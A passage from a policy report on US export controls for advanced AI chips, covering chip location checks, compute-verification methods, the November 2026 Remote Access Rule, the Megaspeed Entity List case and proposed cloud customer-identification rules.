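The ratings are two researchers' judgements, not test results. The "high" rating for signal delay seems generous for a method that exists only as a rudimentary prototype.

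The least familiar idea is random returns, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security would pick serial numbers from a register and give each chip's owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a US embassy or consulate. The disruption would be slight, since one American computing centre already replaces about 0.45% of its A100s and H100s each year because of faults. If 1% of a buyer's chips had gone to China, about 300 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But a smuggler who kept good records might be able to fly a few chips from southern China to Bangkok, only a few hours away, before the deadline. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier, whose records would show where the parcel was sent from, but not where the chip had been before that.

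One recommendation is to use signal delay as the routine check and have inspectors follow up on anomalies. This suits an agency with a dozen officers abroad, because they would visit only the few sites where something looks wrong.

### A radio inside the chip package

Rajaraman and colleagues try to remove the uncertain delays by keeping the signal away from the customer's server. Their design, published in November 2026, puts a 5G radio in the same package as the chip. The verifier's messages go through a private base station that a licensed phone company runs at each approved site.

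Checking a device's location by timing its replies doesn't work with ordinary 5G settings. A device may be able to transmit only once every 10 ms, so honest reply times in the simulation varied by 39 ms, enough to hide a relay of 3,900 km. 5G's low-latency service cut the variation to 2.6 ms. The verifier then rejected 27% of replies relayed over 150 km, 99% of those relayed over 250 km and all of those relayed over 300 km or more.

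The design by Rajaraman and colleagues also stops chips that fail a check. Each successful check gives the chip a short lease, and a missed check pauses it until the next success. Nine misses in a thousand checks raise an alarm. This rule flagged no honest chips, and it flagged every chip whose replies were relayed over 100 km. An earlier scheme would have permanently disabled a chip after one late reply. If one honest reply in a thousand is late, a chip would have only a 37% chance (0.999<sup>1000</sup>) of surviving a thousand checks under that scheme, and in the simulation 11 of 20 honest chips were lost this way.

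Nobody has built the device. The simulation had one chip in each cell, with a clear line of sight to the base station and no other traffic, but a large site would have thousands of chips behind metal racks. Low-latency 5G is also rare outside private industrial networks. The verifier would have to trust a phone company in the buyer's country, and that company may be no harder to bribe than a warehouse manager.

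### What chips compute

A chip that stays in Malaysia may still train a model that a rule or treaty forbids. Ansari's taxonomy covers the main ways to detect or prevent such training and grades each by how close it is to being used.

| Method | Readiness | What it detects or prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | Ready now | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Misses privately owned chips |
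| Counters on the chip | Needs research | How many operations a chip has performed | Existing counters were not built to resist tampering |
| Training logs | Needs research | Whether a declared training run took place as described | Unproven for the largest runs |
| Attestation of software | Needs research | Which program a chip ran | Covers single chips, not large clusters |
| Limits on linking chips | Speculative on the chip; near-term with outside equipment | Prevents large training clusters | Training methods that need little communication |
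| Expiring licences | Needs research | Stops chips that lack a current permit | Buyers' governments may refuse them |
| Inspection of data centres | Ready now | Which chips are present | Labour; no continuous view |

The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers added them to find faults, and the software that controls the chip can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. An operation count also doesn't show whether the chip was running a language model or a weather forecast.

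Logs can give inspectors more information. In one proposal, the chip periodically records a digital fingerprint of the model's weights during training. The developer later gives inspectors its account of the training run, and they repeat a few segments to check whether the fingerprints match. Inspectors must do this on computers that both sides trust not to leak the model, and no such facility exists.

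Scher and Thiergart would use records like these for what they call compute accounting. A data centre declares what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. At a site with 20,000 H100s, inspectors would have to verify more than 96% of a year's chip-hours to rule out one run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An H100 working at 40% of its rated speed performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, so such a run takes about 7 million chip-hours, and the site has 175 million a year.

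Attestation uses a protected area of the chip to sign a statement about which program the chip ran, without revealing the data. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that it ran a safety test or didn't use a forbidden dataset. Ansari finds that the versions available for AI chips don't yet work across many chips at once, so they can't be used for leading training runs. Intel's comparable technology for ordinary processors has also had a long series of security flaws.

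Limits on linking chips rely on the fact that training requires far more communication between chips than use does. Chips training a model together exchange enormous numbers of corrections to it, while a chip answering questions sends out a few bytes per word. One proposal would let a fixed group of chips communicate at full speed but allow less than 1 gigabyte a second to leave the group. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, produces 200 gigabytes of corrections, which would take 200 seconds to send at 1 gigabyte a second. That would drastically slow a run that exchanges corrections every few seconds. But a recent project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its computers only once every 38 minutes, and at that rate the transfer would take 9% of the time.

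A far stricter limit would work better. At 1 megabyte a second, which is still enough for a great deal of text, the same transfer would take more than two days. Scher and Thiergart favour such a limit, and think inspectors could impose it with slightly modified existing equipment and without seeing the operator's code. But it would also block harmless uses that move a lot of data, such as generating video.

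### Inspecting data centres under an agreement

Under a treaty between countries such as the United States and China, each side would have to assume that the other might use a state's resources to cheat. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any.

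Undeclared sites are harder to check. International nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the few factories that make them instead of searching for hidden buildings. Inspectors would also have to check small sites, because several groups of about 5,000 chips might carry out a large training run together. Interviews and whistleblower protections would help, and unlike the electronic methods, they have long been used in other fields.

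One ambitious design adds a secure processor that monitors everything entering and leaving an AI chip, inside a case that destroys the processor's secrets if anyone opens it. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In April 2026 Ansari found that nobody had made one. He estimates that the most important treaty mechanisms need six to eight years or more. He also expects distributed training and new chip factories to weaken the leverage needed to impose them between about 2032 and 2036. His dates are rough, but on this schedule a treaty signed in the next few years would have to rely mainly on on-site inspections.

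### Objections from buyers and sellers

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chips to be tracked. Nvidia denied having put in any backdoors. It repeated in December that its location software contains no "kill switch", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). Beijing has a commercial reason to cast doubt on Nvidia's chips, since it wants companies to buy Huawei's. But a foreign buyer can't easily check what a chip's built-in software does, and American officials would raise the same objection to a Chinese chip with such a feature.

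The objection is much stronger against an off-switch than against a location check. If a chip only signs messages, outsiders gain no power over it. If chips need regular permission to run, whoever issues the permission could shut down another country's data centres, and so could anyone who stole the issuer's key. Some designs would require several governments to approve each shutdown, though nobody has worked out the details. A location check without an off-switch can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but whoever has the chip can still use it fully.

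Chipmakers fear that tracking will reduce their exports. In June 2026 three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that reliable checks would instead speed up export approvals and open new markets. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, citing NBC, notes that the three develop location technology and stand to gain. Both sides are guessing about how buyers will behave. A Malaysian company with nothing to hide might welcome a quicker licence, while a government that already distrusts the United States might choose slower chips that aren't tracked. Much may depend on whether AMD and other American suppliers face the same requirement, because buyers could otherwise avoid it by switching to another American supplier.

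Checking where a chip is raises fewer privacy concerns than checking what it is doing. A delay check can reveal little more than a chip's general area. Records of what a customer computes may expose trade secrets or personal data, and Ansari thinks that no design can offer both perfect verification and perfect privacy. Nvidia's software raises a level of concern between the two, because it collects information about where chips are and how heavily customers use them.

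### The chips already sold

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to add 23 million in 2026. If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December 2026 and the Commerce Department takes the full year allowed, the rule will not cover chips sold in 2027 either. If output grows 2.5-fold each year, those chips would add about 57 million, bringing the total to about 100 million. At the same growth rate, chips sold before the rule would still supply around 40% of the world's computing power at the end of 2028 and 17% at the end of 2029.

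These figures overstate the gap, because many of the older chips already have the keys they need and a software update could make them respond to a landmark. According to TechInformed, Nvidia planned to offer location checks first on Blackwell, which has stronger security features than earlier generations, and was exploring options for older hardware. An owner who wants more chips from Nvidia has a reason to install the update. The people running several hundred thousand smuggled chips in China have no such reason, and location checks will not recover those chips.

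## Renting restricted chips in data centres abroad

A Chinese company that cannot lawfully buy an H100 has less need to smuggle one in if it can rent one from a data centre in Malaysia. The company sends its data and programs over a network, the chips do the calculations in Malaysia, and the finished weights come back as a file. Until November 2026 this was apparently lawful. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that renting abroad supplied more than a third of China's AI computing power, more than either smuggled chips or chips made in China.

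### How the gap arose

The October 2023 chip rule required a licence to send an advanced chip to a third country if the chip was "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly cover a Malaysian data centre that buys the chip itself and rents it to a Chinese customer (National Law Review, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's older advice on cloud services suggested that no licence was needed. But the Bureau seems to have regarded the question as open, since when it issued the rule, it asked the public how to deal with rented computing (Mondaq, *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors*, 2023).

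The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited the gap, but the Bureau abandoned it in May 2025. In guidance that month, the Bureau directed exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. That is enough to power about 8,000 H100s, not counting cooling, and many smaller sites could expect less attention. Demand for chips rose in the countries around China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips.

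On 31 May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still applied when foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies bought chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But it seemed that such a subsidiary could still rent thousands of H100s from a nearby company.

Congress had been trying to change this through the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips through the internet or cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, told colleagues that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau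 had also argued for the bill. It had not become law by mid-November. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

### Which companies rent, and how much

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that data centres abroad would provide about 24% of China's computing power by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027. It placed about three quarters of this capacity in Southeast Asia. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports these figures, citing the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The 24% is well below the share that ChinaTalk's figures imply. The difference may be partly because ChinaTalk made its estimate in spring and Huawei's output grew during the year, but outsiders also have very little data on which to base estimates.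 The forecast for 2027 was made before the new American rule.

There is less evidence about individual companies. Alibaba's cloud business has six data centres in Malaysia, three of them in the southern state of Johor, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also uses data-centre capacity in Johor. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, described by MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that both companies had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Neither source gives a number of chips. The number of data centres Alibaba has is a poor guide to how many restricted chips it uses, because it has needed a licence since 2023 to put such chips in its own buildings, and any chips it rents would be in other companies' buildings.

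### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singaporean cloud company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, 50,000 of which are still publicly unaccounted for.

If the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites are a similar mix to the missing chips, they have the computing power of about 190,000 H100s. That is nearly a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power China rents abroad. Megaspeed would then be a very large supplier, but the share that went to Chinese customers isn't public.

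Megaspeed could apparently rent all of its chips to Chinese companies until November 2026 if it was not Chinese-owned, but sending them to China without a licence would have been illegal. In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether Megaspeed had sent chips there. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. A month later, officials visited Megaspeed, and Nvidia decided to stop selling to it.

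On 23 November 2026, the Bureau added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List and set a presumption that it would refuse licences for all seven. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the Bureau cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, but did not state that any diversion had occurred. The Bureau can list a company on the basis of risk alone, while a conviction would need proof that chips went to a forbidden buyer.

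Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. No one has proven that any of its chips reached China, and it is unclear who ultimately owns the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly asked whether Nvidia knew its customer. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers are looking into whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's investigation.

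The listing's reach is also disputed. McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that it lacks the footnote that usually extends such a ban to foreign-made goods containing US technology. That could matter a great deal, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. A Bureau spokesman rejected this reading in Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, saying that nobody may now export advanced AI chips to Megaspeed, wherever the chips are made.

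Since Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, the listing may have little effect on the company's supply of new Nvidia chips, though it also stops other suppliers. The listing may matter more for replacement parts and software updates, which also need a licence if US export rules cover them. Megaspeed keeps the chips it already has, but whether it can go on renting them to Chinese companies depends mainly on a rule the Bureau issued a week before the listing.

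### What a chip seller must now find out

The Remote Access Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the Bureau collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The Bureau said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

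The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It covers customers headquartered in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, and customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. "Chinese company" is shorthand for all of these below. The procedure for a seller of advanced chips or servers is roughly this:

1. The seller asks the data centre, wherever it is, how much computing power it provides or will provide to Chinese companies.
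2. The seller obtains the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them.
3. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.
4. If Chinese companies will receive more than 12 million TPP of computing power, the seller needs a licence. The Bureau decides each application case by case.
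5. If the data centre later starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, its operator needs authorisation, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

The third step is the most useful for enforcement. Under the earlier rules, a seller was safer if it knew little about its customer's customers. Now the seller has to ask about them, and a data centre that does not answer risks losing its supply of chips. This helps because the Bureau cannot inspect every data centre in Johor, but any that wants Nvidia chips must deal with a seller subject to US law.

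The 12 million TPP limit applies to the computing power that Chinese companies receive, so a very large data centre can stay below it. An H100's TPP is about 15,832, so renting out 758 of them to Chinese companies exceeds the limit. Renting out 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips also exceeds it, according to National Law Review. WilmerHale reads the rule as counting all the Chinese companies at a site together, in which case two unrelated start-ups renting 400 H100s each would take a data centre over the limit. The total also includes "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one computing system between two buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

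The rule also applies when a middleman rents the chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a data centre may be serving a Chinese company if its direct customer is training models for that company or providing models to it. The rule therefore covers a Singaporean contractor that rents 5,000 H100s to train a model for a firm in Beijing, as long as the seller has reason to know about the arrangement.

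The rule has an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products, videos or advertisements that a user sees. The computing must be used only for this purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to the Bureau. The exception suits a company such as ByteDance, whose main product depends on recommendations, but it is hard to police because the same chips can be switched from recommending videos to training a language model on the same day.

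### What 758 chips can do

The limit is low compared with the clusters that leading developers use, but 758 H100s can still train a useful model. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of the H100's rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the cluster delivers:

758 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second

Training DeepSeek's V3, released in late 2024, took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A Chinese company could rent 757 chips, just within the limit, and repeat a training run of that size in about 127 days at 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second.

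The resulting model would probably be better than V3, because training methods have improved. Even if training efficiency rises only threefold a year, the low end of the estimates that Barnett collects, the same computation in late 2026 would match about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with the methods of two years before. But competing with the leading developers would take far more computing power. The smallest cluster in Barnett's range for a frontier run has 10,000 chips, 13 times as many as 758. A cluster of 758 H100s would need nearly 13 months to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

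These figures fit a policy of denial fairly well. The limit prevents the largest training runs on rented chips without affecting small companies and universities. A rule meant to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model of modest size would need a much lower limit.

### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the recipient has no Chinese customers. The Bureau considers the risk of smuggling there higher than normal. Holland & Knight also list a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. For the smuggling schemes that ran through Malaysia and Thailand, the licence requirement is the more important change, because an independent Malaysian company can no longer order H100s just by making a false promise about their use and must first persuade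 the Bureau to grant a licence.

Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need this licence to receive chips in the five countries, but the exporter must send the Bureau monthly reports naming the parties, product, quantity and computing power. The exclusion probably gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which may wait months for permission to expand. American companies still can't rent freely to Chinese customers, because section 744.24 has no exception for data centres they operate abroad. For example, Amazon could install new chips in a Johor data centre without a licence but still need one to rent Alibaba the equivalent of 800 H100s from that site.

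Other provisions deal with chips that foundries make for Chinese designers. The new rule removes two of the ways a foundry could show, under the January 2025 rule, that an advanced chip was not restricted. The change applies to designers with a base or parent in China, certain other countries or the five newly controlled ones. The Bureau must now generally have approved or authorised the designer. Holland & Knight warn that this will immediately disrupt Israeli chip designers, although few of them are suspected of working for Huawei.

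### Existing operators and the claim about the past

Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the Bureau didn't specify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. The threat may still work, because an operator that has borrowed heavily to build a data centre needs the next generation of chips. But the Bureau has been slow to decide on licences, so an operator that applies at the end of December may still be waiting when the deadline passes.

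Operators also have to decide whether to report past rentals. The Bureau claims in the rule's preamble that much of this renting was already unlawful. It now reads the 2023 wording "for an entity" as covering chips for a data centre in which a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. On this reading, a Malaysian operator that bought H100s in 2024 and rented most of them to ByteDance needed a licence all along. The Bureau advises companies in this position to report themselves.

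The older reading and the new section have different limits, so an arrangement can fall under one and not the other:

| H100s rented to one Chinese company | Data centre's total | New limit of 12 million TPP | Bureau's reading of the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 800 | Below | Covered |
| 700 | 20,000 | Below | Not covered |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | Above | Not covered |
| 15,000 | 20,000 | Above | Covered |

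Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's assertions about past deals "significant but contestable". The best evidence against them is the Bureau's own conduct. It asked for comments in 2023 on how to handle rented computing, told the industry that computing capacity was not an export, and supported a bill that would give it the authority it now claims it already had. Other accounts, including A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), treat renting as possible under the earlier law. Reuters attributes the growth of data centres in countries such as Singapore partly to this gap in the law.

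The Bureau's reading has some merit, however. If a Malaysian company buys 10,000 chips only because a Chinese customer has signed a contract to use all of them, it is natural to say that the chips were "for" that customer. The argument is much weaker for a general cloud company whose Chinese business happened to grow to more than half of its total. Prosecutors would struggle in either case, because a criminal conviction under the export law requires a wilful violation, and a defendant could point to the Bureau's published advice.

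The claim could also make the 90-day procedure less effective. An operator that applies for a licence tells the Bureau who its Chinese customers are and how much they use. If one customer has more than half the capacity, the application amounts to evidence of what the Bureau considers an old offence. Some operators may quietly end the contract instead, which would serve the rule's purpose, but others may hide the contract.

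The Bureau's authority over future rentals is uncertain too. Controlling which kinds of data centre a chip can be shipped to is a fairly ordinary use of export law. Requiring a Malaysian company to get American permission to change tenants, years after it received the chips, is closer to regulating a service, and WilmerHale doubt that Congress has clearly allowed it. The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this if it passed.

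### Ways round the rule

The rule applies to chips outside the United States. National Law Review observes that chips installed in an American data centre have never been exported, so section 744.24 doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting them there. A company that loses access to 5,000 rented H100s in Johor could try to rent the same number in Virginia. American authorities have direct authority over the provider there, but the provider must first know who the customer is. Separate proposals would therefore require US cloud companies to identify foreign customers.

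A Chinese company can also spread its rentals across several providers, because the limit applies to one data centre or a linked group. Ten unconnected providers could each rent the company 750 H100s without a licence, for a total of 7,500. Training one model across all ten would be awkward, since the chips would have to exchange results over ordinary networks, though methods that need little communication are making it easier. If the company joined the sites with its own software, the Bureau could argue that they had become linked, but each operator would see only its own 750 chips. Many other jobs don't need the sites to be connected. A developer can run separate experiments at each site, or produce training data at nine of them and train at the tenth.

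Running a finished model, called inference, is the easiest work to divide among providers with little loss, because each copy uses a small group of chips and answers its own users. The limit applies to inference as well as training, so a Chinese company that wants to serve millions of people abroad from one large site will need a licence. But if its model is open-weight, a non-Chinese company can rent as many chips as it likes and offer the model to its own non-Chinese customers. To apply the limit, the Bureau would have to show that the non-Chinese company was doing this for the Chinese developer, which might depend on whether the developer received a share of the revenue.

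Ownership checks depend on accurate documents. The Bureau wrote the test to cover indirect ownership and control so that Chinese companies could not avoid it through restructurings or spin-offs, but a nominee shareholder with a Singaporean passport may still satisfy a data centre that wants the business. Investigators have been looking into Megaspeed since 2024 without publicly establishing who owns it, and a salesperson relying on a questionnaire is unlikely to do better. The term "headquartered" has also been difficult to apply, and in 2023 the Bureau asked for comments on how to define it.

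Chips from outside the American supply chain are a smaller gap in the controls for now. Huawei could equip data centres in Malaysia with chips made by SMIC, and Washington would have little power over the supplier. But Huawei produces far fewer chips than Nvidia and has plenty of buyers in China. Chinese developers also gain little from renting Huawei chips in Malaysia, because they can buy them at home.

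Finally, the Bureau can grant licences. It approved about a quarter of the chips requested for China itself and could treat rentals the same way. If the Institute for Progress's estimate of rented capacity is right, even perfect enforcement with no licences would remove at most about 24% of China's computing power. The loss would be reduced by whatever capacity Chinese companies could rent again within the limit or in the United States.

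### What host countries can do

Countries that host data centres can get information that American officials can't. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. Comparing the two figures is a good way to check for smuggling. A site that has imported 20,000 H100s should draw about 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, when the chips are in full use. If it draws 5, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else.

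The same figures can't show who rents the chips. A data centre uses as much power for a Chinese customer as for a Malaysian one, and 758 H100s draw only about a megawatt, which would hardly show in a large site's electricity bill. To help enforce the limit on renting, Malaysia would also have to collect customer lists. It has less reason to want them, because American law, not Malaysian law, forbids the rentals, and Chinese tenants helped pay for the building boom in Johor.

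The US government has given host governments reasons to cooperate. When the Bureau reviews a licence for one of the five countries, it will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well its officials work with the Bureau, according to a second article in National Law Review (2026). Better controls could therefore help local companies get more chips. The Commerce Department also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations.

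China is pushing back against the rule. Its foreign ministry called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised unspecified measures to protect Chinese interests. President Trump has suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Malaysia and Singapore trade heavily with China, so their officials have at least as much reason as Lutnick to avoid provoking it.

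## Identifying cloud customers and large training runs

The Remote Access Rule and its new due diligence duties apply to data centres outside the United States. Companies told the Commerce Department in 2021 that cloud providers inside the country normally ask new customers for an email address and a payment method, and have no common practice beyond that. A Chinese company that the rule blocks from using data centres in Malaysia could therefore try an American provider through a company with a different name.

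One proposed remedy is to regulate cloud companies like banks. Banks must identify their customers, including the people behind a company, keep records of their checks, and report suspicious transactions. Governments can't watch every payment, so they require banks to do some of the monitoring. Cloud companies could do the same for computing power, since they assign the chips and bill customers for them. They can also cut a customer off immediately, which nobody can do to the owner of a smuggled server.

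### Two executive orders and an unfinished rule

The United States first tried to identify cloud customers to stop foreign hackers, who were renting American servers, launching attacks from them and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for providers to also report any foreign customer who used their chips to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed that January, combined the two requirements.

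As far as public records show, no cloud company has to follow these rules in December 2026. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The 2021 order seems to have survived, since a March 2026 presidential notice on GovInfo, the government's document site, still lists it among the measures against foreign hacking. But that order only tells the Department to write rules. The proposal created no immediate obligations either, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*. AGORA's database entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, still lists the rule as proposed, and no final version seems to have followed. The Department could finish the rule on identity checks under the 2021 order, but requiring reports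 on training runs would probably need a new legal basis.

### What the proposal asked of providers

The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", the rental of computers on which customers run software of their own choosing. Each American provider would have had to write a customer identification programme and follow it:

1. The provider finds out who the customer is and who its beneficial owners are, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of it or exercises substantial control over it.
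2. If the customer and all the owners are American, the provider can stop there.
3. If any of them is foreign, the provider collects names, addresses, payment details, contact details and the internet addresses used to reach the account, and verifies the identities.
4. The provider keeps these records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.
5. Each year the provider certifies to the Department that it has reviewed and updated the programme.

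Many cloud customers rent from a reseller, a company that buys capacity from a large provider and sells it on. The proposal made the American provider responsible for its foreign resellers. Each reseller needed a similar programme, and the provider had to end its relationship with a reseller within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed its failings.

A provider also had 15 days to report a covered training run, either after the run took place or after the provider learned of it. A provider that deliberately avoided learning the facts was treated as knowing them. The report would name the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected dates, the chip type and how the customer protects the weights.

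The Department of Commerce never said how large a training run had to be to count. It left the technical conditions to later notices, which it could update as the technology changed. Executive Order 14110 had set a provisional test, under which a run counted if it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a cluster in a single data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second.

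That capacity equals about 101,000 H100s. A developer with 50,000 H100s, working at 40% of their rated speed, could have performed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 59 days without meeting the test. A developer who split the run between two sites could also have avoided meeting it. The Department could have closed these gaps in its notices, but the gaps show how hard it is to describe a dangerous training run by its equipment.

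### What a provider can see

Without reading any of a customer's data or code, a provider knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies add up each customer's computing from these records and report it twice a year:

*FLOP* = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. A provider that can't measure it can assume a typical value or estimate it from the chips' power use.

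Suppose a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Even at 100%, they would perform only 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or about 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. The bill is therefore enough to rule out a completed run of 10<sup>26</sup> on these chips, but not to confirm a run of 10<sup>25</sup>, because the customer may have spent the two months running a model that answers questions from the public.

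Network traffic and power use help to distinguish training from inference. Training produces heavy, regular traffic between chips, and their power use tends to rise and fall in step. Chips that serve the public exchange much less data, and their load follows users' waking hours. But this distinction has become less clear. Developers now do a good deal of training by letting a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, and the attempts are ordinary inference. Generating training data around the clock is also inference, but it has no daily rhythm.

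A customer can also disguise the signals, for instance by running useless calculations to smooth out the power use. A classifier tested only on customers with nothing to hide will therefore probably do worse against someone trying to fool it. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying work by power use and similar measures is likely to be difficult when the adversary is a government, but more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code. The inspectors could then record what known jobs look like on that hardware and compare unknown jobs with them.

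Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs a year, ten of which are reportable training runs, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of the reportable runs and 95% of the other jobs. It will flag nine or ten of the reportable runs and about 50 of the others, so about five out of six alarms will be false. The classifier is still useful, because a compliance officer can telephone 60 customers. If the provider ran it on a million small jobs, it would wrongly flag about 50,000.

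### How a customer can stay out of sight

The easiest way to evade the 2024 proposal would have been to pose as a US customer. The rule would not have applied to an account once the provider had decided that the customer and its owners were all US persons. Providers would have had to exercise "reasonable due diligence" over such claims, but the smuggling cases show how much a plausible company can get away with, and a shell company that rented chips would not need a warehouse to store them.

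Foreign owners could also have divided their shares. If five people each own 20% of a company, none of them reaches 25%, and the provider has to decide whether any of them exercises "substantial control". The Department had not settled on a definition of that term and asked for comments. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that software could search corporate filings for hidden links to restricted companies, but they caution that its results depend on the quality of its data. They rate stricter identity checks as moderately effective, meaning a sophisticated buyer can still evade them.

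They have less faith in comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business, and they give this check a low rating. A small biology laboratory that rents a huge cluster would stand out, but a better-prepared customer could set up or buy a company whose business explains the computing.

When a cloud provider sells through a reseller, the provider sees one large account, and only the reseller knows who the users are. A dishonest reseller in another country can fabricate complete customer records. The proposal also excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, as the industry had asked, so a customer turned away in Virginia might have opened an account with a subsidiary in Singapore.

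If a customer divides its work among several providers, each provider sees only part of it. American banks face a similar problem. They must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to avoid the report, which is a crime under US law. A rule for cloud customers could also prohibit splitting rentals to avoid reporting, but someone would first have to notice the split. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that cloud companies share warning signs with each other, as American banks are already allowed to do.

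None of these measures applies to a developer that owns its data centres. Google trains its models on its own chips, so it has no separate provider to file a report. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power, but the proposal would not have covered them because they are American customers. A government that wants to know about these companies' training runs has to require the companies themselves to report them.

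### Lessons from banking

Banks' record is discouraging. In a 2011 report on illicit financial flows, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize or freeze less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Ronald Pol, who researches money-laundering policy, calculated in 2020 that firms spend more than a hundred times as much on compliance as governments recover from criminals.

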